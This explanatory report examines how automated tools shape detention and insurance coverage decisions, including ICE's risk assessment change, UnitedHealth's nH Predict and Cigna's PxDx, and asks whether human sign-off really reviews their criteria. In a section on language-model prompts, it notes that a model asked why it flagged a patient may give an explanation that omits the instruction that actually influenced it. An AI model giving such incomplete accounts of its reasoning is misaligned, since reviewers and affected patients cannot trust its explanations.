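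ICE could have made this change without altering how the program assessed danger or flight risk. An auditor who checked only those assessments might have found no difference in their quality, because the change affected the last step, where an assessment becomes a recommendation.

According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, which drew on reporting by Reuters and other outlets, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed "release" as a recommendation to bring the process into line with an executive order by President Trump. An ICE spokesman said the program could still make recommendations about bond, which conflicts with the plaintiffs' account, and that officers always made the final decision.

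The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's records on these decisions and, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, had to sue to get them. David Hausman, a doctoral student in political science at Stanford, analysed the data for the plaintiffs:

| Decisions by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
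| Bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low-risk people detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

ICE denied having any policy against release and said that its officers considered each case. It pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or pending charges, and that more people nationally were missing hearings after release. Judge Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained an abrupt change in 2017, since ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had suddenly changed, and the evidence showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. He concluded that ICE's own data strongly showed a policy against release and that ICE could not credibly dispute it.

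The plaintiffs had no memo setting out the policy, and Hellerstein did not require one. He cited earlier cases in which courts had inferred an unwritten rule from an agency's consistent actions. In one, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. An agency may change a policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, even if the policy is visible only in its conduct.

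The figures don't show how much the altered program contributed to the later fall in releases. ABA Journal cites a 2015 Department of Homeland Security report that found the program had recommended release only 0.6 per cent of the time by December 2013. Yet the New York office released around 40 per cent of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, with or without bond, so officers must often have released people without a recommendation from the program to do so. Much of the later fall probably came from what officers believed their superiors wanted, with the altered program as one sign of it.

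The person in detention could see none of this. José Velesaca, one of the two named plaintiffs, received notice of the statute that governed his detention, ICE's decision not to set bond, and his right to ask an immigration judge to review that decision. Such a review can take weeks to get, and it concerns the individual's own circumstances. Hellerstein doubted that such an appeal could address an office-wide policy.

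ICE changed the program on purpose, and the government said so when journalists asked. It is harder to establish that ICE deliberately hid a no-release policy. Hellerstein's finding was preliminary. He made it to decide whether to restrain ICE while the case continued, and the case ended in a settlement. According to the settlement order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2022), ICE did not concede that it had ever had such a policy.

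The injunction told ICE not to treat people more strictly than it had before June 2017. NYCLU (2020) later told the court that ICE was still using the altered program, citing testimony from ICE's own witness. The settlement also seems to have changed little. Newsday reports that a judge later found the office in "noncompliance" because only 0.8 per cent of cases between March 2022 and February 2025 had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in bond. The court also ordered continued monitoring, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, one of the organisations that brought the case.

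### Instructions to a language model

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An organisation that uses one to sort cases gives it a prompt, which contains instructions and usually the documents to assess. Any sentence in the prompt can act as a criterion.

The insurer in the rehabilitation claim might replace its length-of-stay model with a language model that reads the nurses' notes. An employee might then write this instruction: "Flag patients who no longer need inpatient rehabilitation. Patients who can walk ten metres with a frame usually do not." The policy promises necessary care and mentions no distance. The instruction's second sentence may still cause the model to flag a patient who can walk twelve metres but cannot climb the stairs to her bedroom.

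In one respect this is easier to review than a model trained to predict length of stay, because the ten-metre rule is in plain English that a lawyer could read in a few seconds. A reviewer can also delete the rule and run the same notes again. She should run each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to identical text. If the flag usually disappears without the rule, she has found the criterion that produced it.

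The rest of the instruction is harder to inspect. The employee did not define "need", so the model relies on associations it learned in training, and reading the prompt will not reveal them. Asking the model why it flagged the patient may not help either, because its answer can leave out the sentence that influenced its decision.

The software around the model can add criteria too. If it passes only the first 20 pages of each file to the model and the therapist's assessment is on page 40, patients with long files lose their best evidence. The programmer may have set the cutoff only to keep the text within a size limit, and probably nobody chose it as a rule about coverage.

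The employee who wrote the ten-metre sentence might have known that it narrowed the policy and kept it out of the letters, or might have meant it only as a helpful hint. Drafts and emails could show which. A reviewer would also need the exact prompt in use on the day of the decision, just as they would need the exact version of a model's weights, but anyone with access can reword a prompt in a minute without retraining the model.

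## Health insurance claims and the criteria behind a denial

The invented rehabilitation claim closely resembles a real case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They say UnitedHealth let the nH Predict program decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth says doctors made those decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on who is right.

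### How a claim moves through a private Medicare plan

Older Americans can get Medicare, their public health insurance, through a private insurer under Medicare Advantage. The insurer contracts with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how its plans handle care in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews each request for admission (prior authorization) and then periodically reviews whether the patient still needs to be there (continued stay review).

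A care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, collects the patient's records. She can approve the care but cannot deny it. If she cannot tell whether it is medically necessary, she passes the case to a medical director, a physician who decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. Someone who could have the same therapy at home does not qualify. This criterion is public and fairly specific, and it does not include how long similar patients usually stay.

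When coverage is about to end, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Only members who appeal receive the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, so patients have to decide whether to appeal before they see the detailed grounds. CMS regulates both documents, so UnitedHealth did not create this sequence on its own.

### What nH Predict does, and what UnitedHealth says it does not do

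nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and returns the number of days she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of insurers. *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, a summary of the complaint on the website ClassAction.org, lists the alleged inputs as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group confirms that the program estimates length of stay from similar patients. It adds that the reports also cover how much function a patient may regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

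The most damaging allegation, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, is that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

One per cent of 14 days is about three hours, so a coordinator could meet such a target for a single patient only by ending cover on the predicted day. The target makes more sense as an average, but its effect then depends on how many patients are averaged. Suppose the model predicts 14-day stays and is right on average, but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of 8 days. If staff decided every case on its merits, the average for 10,000 patients would still fall within 1 per cent of the prediction about nine times in ten. The average for one coordinator's 100 patients would do so only about one time in seven. A company-wide target could therefore be a harmless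 check on the model, but the same target for individual employees would penalise most of those who ignored the prediction and judged each patient properly.

UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says that only medical directors refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes a company statement that described the tool as a way for clinical staff to suggest care and help families plan the next step.

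UnitedHealth Group acknowledges one use of nH Predict that bears on coverage, which is to help coordinators set the dates on which they will review whether a stay is still necessary. The company says that coordinators choose the final date by clinical judgement, and notes that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

The date of a review can affect how long cover lasts, even when the doctor is conscientious. Suppose two patients could both manage at home from day 13. The program predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other, so their coordinators schedule reviews for day 13 and day 22. A doctor applies Medicare's test correctly both times, yet the second patient gets nine more days of cover. The prediction was in effect the criterion for when cover ended, although a doctor made both decisions without looking at it. Even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely true, the program therefore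 has some influence over how long patients stay.

### From the first complaint to two contract claims

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and the other plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses UnitedHealth of using artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals". Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx.

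The plaintiffs' individual stories are less conclusive than they first appear. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists ten refusals during patients' stays, all within about 19 days of the start of the stay. But even under honest individual review, many patients recovering from similar injuries might leave after two or three weeks. The evidence would be stronger if each refusal fell on that patient's predicted discharge day. UnitedHealth also disputes some of the facts. For example, one plaintiff, Frank Perry, says naviHealth denied a request made for him, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's records show that it approved the request.

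In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they rested on. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, he reasoned that the court could resolve these two by reading the insurance documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

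The ruling let the case proceed but narrowed it. A plaintiff might now win by proving that doctors routinely adopted the prediction, without proving that she needed another day of care, and UnitedHealth might win by proving that doctors made the decisions themselves, even if the predictions were poor. The court may never decide whether a predicted length of stay is a proper ground for ending coverage.

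The plaintiffs also argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise to give written statements accurately listing every basis for a refusal. UnitedHealth Group replies that the plaintiffs point to no specific provision, and quotes one that promises "a written statement that explains why we said no". That wording might still be enough for the plaintiffs if they could show that a prediction decided a case, because a notice that mentioned only medical necessity would not have explained why the insurer said no.

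### What the order of March 2026 opened and what it kept closed

Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted to start with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors, and to seek judgment on the named plaintiffs' claims before going further. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her *Order* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, dated 9 March, specified which documents the company had to hand over.

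The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, who developed it, what they hoped it would achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to disclose its projected savings from buying naviHealth, what its internal AI Review Board had said about the program, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined staff who recommended care. For 300 members of the proposed class, it had to name the staff involved in ending coverage. UnitedHealth had objected that a complete list would include thousands of people.

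But Elkins did not require disclosure of "the data, rules, source code, and medical guidelines that nH Predict is based on". National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) wrongly reports that she granted in full the request about the program's development. It also says that she denied the requests about the acquisition and employee incentives, but she granted both in part.

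She excluded the material because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had argued that documents about the program's use would show whether it replaced doctors. The argument is reasonable on that question, since source code cannot show whether a doctor read the nurses' notes. But the exclusion prevents the plaintiffs from examining the prediction itself.

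Without the data and the program, the plaintiffs cannot check why earlier patients' stays ended or rerun a prediction with a corrected entry. An adjustment written into the program, like the 97 per cent rule in New York's DNA software, could affect thousands of predictions, and the plaintiffs would learn of it only if an employee had described it in another document. Elkins also refused their request for documents on whether nH Predict complied with generally accepted medical standards, because she considered the request too broad.

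They can still study the system from outside. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce nH Predict's outcome reports and data on class members' claims. If the reports can be matched to the claims, an expert could compare the day cover ended with the day the program predicted.

A close match would not prove the plaintiffs' case, though. UnitedHealth says that predictions help set review dates, so refusals would cluster around the predicted day even if every doctor decided independently. The expert would have to compare the decisions made at those reviews with the patients' notes. UnitedHealth's account would look credible if doctors regularly extended the stays of patients whose notes showed that they still needed daily care, and refused the others. It would not look credible if patients lost cover at nearly the same rate whether or not their notes showed that need.

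At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) set 14 October 2026 as the due date for the plaintiffs' expert evidence. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had earlier given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both of these dates may change, because the court asked the parties at the hearing to propose new dates for later steps.

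At the September hearing, Elkins also let UnitedHealth add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally bars customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator, which matters here because the plaintiffs want part of their premiums back. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they say that members would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. They cite an earlier ruling by the same court that the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. The outcome may therefore depend partly on how much UnitedHealth told CMS about the program.

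### Why reversed appeals do not give a 90 per cent error rate

The best-known number in the case is an alleged error rate of 90 per cent. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the complaint as saying that UnitedHealth knew of this rate, and knew that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal.

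At the alleged rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. If the appeal decisions are all correct, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 99,800 denials never had a second review, so the proportion of wrong denials overall could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

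In general, if patients appeal a proportion a of denials and win a proportion r of their appeals, the true proportion of wrong denials, e, must satisfy:

a × r ≤ e ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

Applying the 90 per cent figure to all denials means assuming that the patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did. Their cases may have been weaker, since people are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks the refusal was a mistake. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some have no family to do it for them.

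Industry figures give narrower but still very wide ranges. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published more recent figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives reversal rates for three kinds of facility. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above.

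| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% | about 98% |
| Admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Admission to inpatient rehabilitation | about a third | 43% | about 14% | about 81% |
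| Admission to a long-term care hospital | about a third | 36% | about 12% | about 79% |

The reversal rate ranges from 36 to 95 per cent depending on the type of care, so the rate for one kind of denial is not a reliable guide to the rate for another. All the rows except the first concern requests made in advance, whereas Lokken's family was fighting a decision to end care he was already getting.

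Even a reliable count of wrong denials would not measure nH Predict's error rate. The program predicts a length of stay for every patient, but a count of denials leaves out patients whose stays were not cut short. It also misses wrong predictions that a doctor overruled before they led to a denial. Appeal figures omit wrongful approvals too, because patients do not appeal when their care is approved.

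The reversals are still evidence of a problem. According to Patrick Connole, the inspector general concluded from them that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were a cause for concern. An insurer that concedes nearly every appeal has reason to ask why its first reviewers got those cases wrong. They may have applied the criterion badly or decided without records that the patient's doctor supplied later. Either way, the patient had to appeal to get care she was entitled to.

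A random sample would give a much better estimate. If independent doctors reviewed 400 unappealed denials chosen at random, without seeing the insurer's decision or the program's output, they could normally estimate the share that was wrong to within about 5 percentage points. They would need the patients' records but not access to the software.

### Denial rates after naviHealth took over

In October 2024 the majority staff of the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. naviHealth had begun reviewing cases for UnitedHealth in July 2019. The U.S. District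 Court for the District of Minnesota cited the increase when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, so that the plaintiffs could compare the insurer's practices before and after naviHealth began its reviews.

It is unclear how much of this increase nH Predict caused. UnitedHealth acquired naviHealth's reviewers and procedures along with the program, so the figures before and after 2019 reflect all three changes. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing homes during those years. The documents that Elkins ordered might help separate these effects, particularly any that describe what managers told staff to do differently.

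Denial rates give another reason to look beyond the program. The Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports the inspector general's finding that naviHealth denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. Both rates were higher than when insurers reviewed requests themselves or used another contractor. But UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of facility, and Elkins accepted this when she excluded them from discovery. If that is correct, something else accounts for the highest denial rates, and the lawsuit will not reveal what it is.

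Becker's reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the denials of skilled nursing admission that its members appealed. That figure comes from the inspector general's study of requests from June 2024, but UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the nH Predict algorithm for prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, critics who cite these reversals as proof that the algorithm fails are probably blaming the wrong part of the process.

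One pattern in the report may reflect an unstated criterion. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care when the patient already lived in a nursing home, against 11 per cent for everyone else. Reviewers may have assumed that residents could get enough care where they were. For some residents, that would be a legitimate application of Medicare's test, since they might not need skilled care every day. But if reviewers applied the assumption to residents automatically, they would be using a rule that is not in Medicare's criteria. To find out, someone would have to compare residents with other patients who had similar medical needs.

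Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says the inspector general's work ignored well-documented concerns about wide variation in the cost and quality of such care. Those concerns are a fair argument for reviewing requests, but they don't explain why insurers reversed 95 per cent of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed.

### Whether a prediction counts as a criterion that insurers must disclose

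Federal rules require insurers to disclose some of their criteria. In April 2023 CMS issued a rule that lets Medicare Advantage insurers write internal coverage criteria only where Medicare's own are not fully established. Insurers must publish those criteria, along with the evidence and reasoning behind them. A separate regulation, issued by the Department of Labor in 2000, covers employer health plans. A plan that relies on an internal "rule, guideline, protocol, or other similar criterion" to deny a claim must either state the criterion in its denial notice or say that it used one and offer a free copy.

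Both rules seem to have been intended for written standards. A prediction that one patient will need 14 days is hard to call a guideline, because it applies to nobody else. An instruction to stop paying on the predicted day fits the rules' wording much more easily, since it applies to every patient and someone had to adopt it. The alleged 1 per cent target might also qualify if it determined when staff ended cover. The Department of Labor's phrase "other similar criterion" seems broad enough to include a threshold applied to a model's score.

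The insurer can avoid the question by denying that it relied on the prediction. UnitedHealth says its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria, which are public, so by its account it has no internal criterion to publish. A patient who suspects otherwise would need evidence of how the insurer made the decision, and she is unlikely to get it without suing.

Medicare's rules may also discourage insurers from admitting that they relied on a prediction. In a February 2024 memo, CMS told insurers they could use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but could not end care based on that prediction alone. An insurer that published "we stop paying on the predicted day" as a criterion would be admitting that it broke this rule. Disclosure works well for criteria that insurers believe they may lawfully use, but they have a strong incentive to omit forbidden ones.

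An employer plan might admit that it relied on a model and send the patient a free copy of it. The regulation does not say what a copy of a learned criterion should contain, so a file of model weights might satisfy the regulation's literal wording and still be useless to the patient.

### A federal pilot that pays vendors from savings

In January 2026 CMS began a pilot that brought a similar form of review into original Medicare, where patients do not go through a private insurer. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected services in six states. CMS has contracted with technology companies that use AI and other software to help check whether a request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules. HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that original Medicare required fewer than 400,000 prior authorization reviews in 2023, while private plans made nearly 50 million.

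CMS pays these companies a share of the spending their reviews avert, so they have a financial interest in refusals. They can gain even from a wrongful refusal if the doctor and patient give up. The low appeal rates in private plans are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

CMS says licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request. To understand a refusal, a patient would still need to know how the software selected the request and presented it to the clinician. The coverage rules are public, but they do not show when a program treats a missing scan or an ambiguous note as a reason for doubt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has sued to obtain records about the pilot.

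## Human sign-off without examination of the criteria

UnitedHealth and CMS both answer criticism of their software by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. How much this protects a patient depends on what the clinician does before signing off. In nominal human review, a person approves a system's recommendation without examining the grounds for it. The reviewer may be a well-qualified doctor with full authority to disagree.

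### How a signature hides the operative criterion

In the invented rehabilitation claim, suppose a doctor opens a queue of forty patients whose predicted stays end that day, selects them all and clicks "deny". The insurer's file on the 79-year-old woman now contains a doctor's name, a date and the words "not medically necessary". The 14-day prediction remains in another system, if anyone keeps it.

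Anyone who reads the file later will find what looks like a medical opinion. An appeals officer will ask whether the opinion was reasonable and may defer to it because a doctor signed it. The doctor could testify truthfully that she agreed with the denial. The prediction may never come up unless somebody asks how long she spent on the nurses' notes.

Signing off on decisions without review can also introduce errors into later software. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that tools trained on an insurer's past decisions treat its old denials as correct. If doctors signed those denials without reading them, the new model learns from the old software's output as if it were clinical judgement.

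### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records and interviews with former employees, that the insurer Cigna denied certain claims in bulk. Its system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks whether the list pairs the procedure with the diagnosis. If it doesn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and Cigna's medical directors sign the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty.

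According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken about thirty doctors working full time over the same two months.

Cigna built the system because ordinary review was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial normally passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it did so after its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review could cost more than that,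 so the saving depended on not carrying one out.

Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to the company after the investigation. She cited the high reversal rate for prior authorization denials and suggested that Cigna's customers might likewise be paying for care their insurance should cover. Her concern was reasonable, but those reversals are weak evidence of errors in PxDx, which deals with inexpensive tests that patients have already had.

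Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial after treatment does not stop anyone from getting care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, told reporters that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

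Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides in that lawsuit filed. Cigna said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure.

Cigna may be right about the time, but its description does not mention the patient's medical records. A doctor who only compares the two codes with the policy repeats what the software has already done. She may catch a programming error but cannot discover that the patient had a good reason for an unusual test.

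Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and its letter, signed by Dopke, a Cigna doctor, said the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

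PxDx uses a written list, so its criterion is much easier to state than one learned from data. Cigna says its letters identify the coverage policy behind each denial. If so, the signature hides only the fact that no doctor considered whether the patient was an exception. A letter explaining that software had not found his diagnosis on a list would have been more useful to van Terheyden than "not medically necessary," because he could have asked his doctor to explain why the list did not fit his case.

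### The lawsuit over who made the decision

Six patients challenged PxDx in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) determined which of their claims could continue. At that stage, Judge Dale Drozd generally had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure.

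The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, since the patients themselves said that doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans because, he reasoned, it would treat an algorithm's output as a medical director's decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

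Cigna's medical officer Julie Kessel swore that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter with the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that three of the six patients had received no such letter. Those three had sued without knowing whether PxDx had denied their insurance claims. They had no evidence to contradict Kessel, so Drozd dismissed their legal claims about the system.

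Another patient, Randall Rentsch, alleged that a 2016 letter did mention PxDx, though he said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article. Partly because of that letter, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that he had filed two of his three claims too late. Cigna has since denied sending the letter. Under the court's reasoning, a letter that names the program can count against a patient who delays suing, even if he did not understand what the name meant.

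Drozd also dismissed every patient's claim for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that covered their care. The rest of the case is about how Cigna makes its decisions. If the patients win, the court could order Cigna to change its procedure, but doctors who then read the files might uphold many of the same denials.

The parties to the case are still gathering evidence. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed on 24 August. They asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their request to represent a class on 29 October 2026. Lawyers in a similar Connecticut case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses.

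### Whether people catch a system's errors

Governments have long treated a human reviewer as the main safeguard against faulty software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight required of them, and that the policies let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for harm. He argued that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win approval in a democratic public review. Human oversight is nonetheless fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

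Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. An insurer controls how much effort disagreement takes, and it makes agreement easier if it lets a doctor approve fifty denials with one click but requires a written paragraph to overturn one.

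Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the U.S. Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, then could change their answer after seeing advice. Switching to follow incorrect advice counted as automation bias. The rate was 9.0 per cent in one group (143 cases) and 3.9 per cent in the other (20 cases). But these participants had already given an answer of their own, while a doctor who signs a batch has formed no view. The experiment also did not test whether people notice problems that the system fails to flag.

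Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of those nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the outcome or knowledge of the subject. When specialists did work resembling their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to check.

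This is good evidence that a doctor can review a recommendation properly, but her incentives are also crucial. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and naviHealth's alleged 1 per cent target would have put similar pressure on staff. Specialists also make mistakes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after an AI showed them a wrong answer.

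A reviewer's behaviour can also change over time. The same work cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns of the opposite change in medicine, where doctors who rely on a system may gradually lose the skill to check it. A trial in the first month of use therefore can't establish how reviewers will behave after two years.

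### Laws that depend on a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have real influence, with the authority and competence to change the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* therefore goes too far in arguing that companies need only set up human review departments to avoid the restriction. But the person affected rarely knows what the reviewer did, and the organisation has little reason to disclose that the reviewer did nothing.

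In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The judgment narrowed a gap in which the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision.

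Outcomes can partly show whether a lender draws strongly on a score. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the result, whoever signs. If they refuse 60 and the files explain why the other 40 were approved, the staff seem to be making their own decisions. The judgment has a limit, however, because the Regulation permits automated decisions under a contract or with the person's consent. The main safeguards for those decisions include a right to human intervention, which can also be nominal.

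Some American states have instead required a doctor to decide. Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because doctors approved the denials. Drozd was not persuaded, and observed that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also found that federal law on employer health plans, which displaces many state claims against such plans, did not override the California rule.

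California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an AI tool from itself denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law, effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

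These laws specify who must make the decision and, increasingly, what that person must consider. They do not require her to learn how the software reached its recommendation or to note in the file that it made one. In the rehabilitation claim, a doctor could comply by reading the nurses' notes, without recording the prediction that put the patient in her queue. The *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs argue that a neighbouring provision obliges insurers to give the true reasons for a denial. That duty could require an insurer to disclose the prediction if it was the real reason, but a patient would first have to prove that it was.

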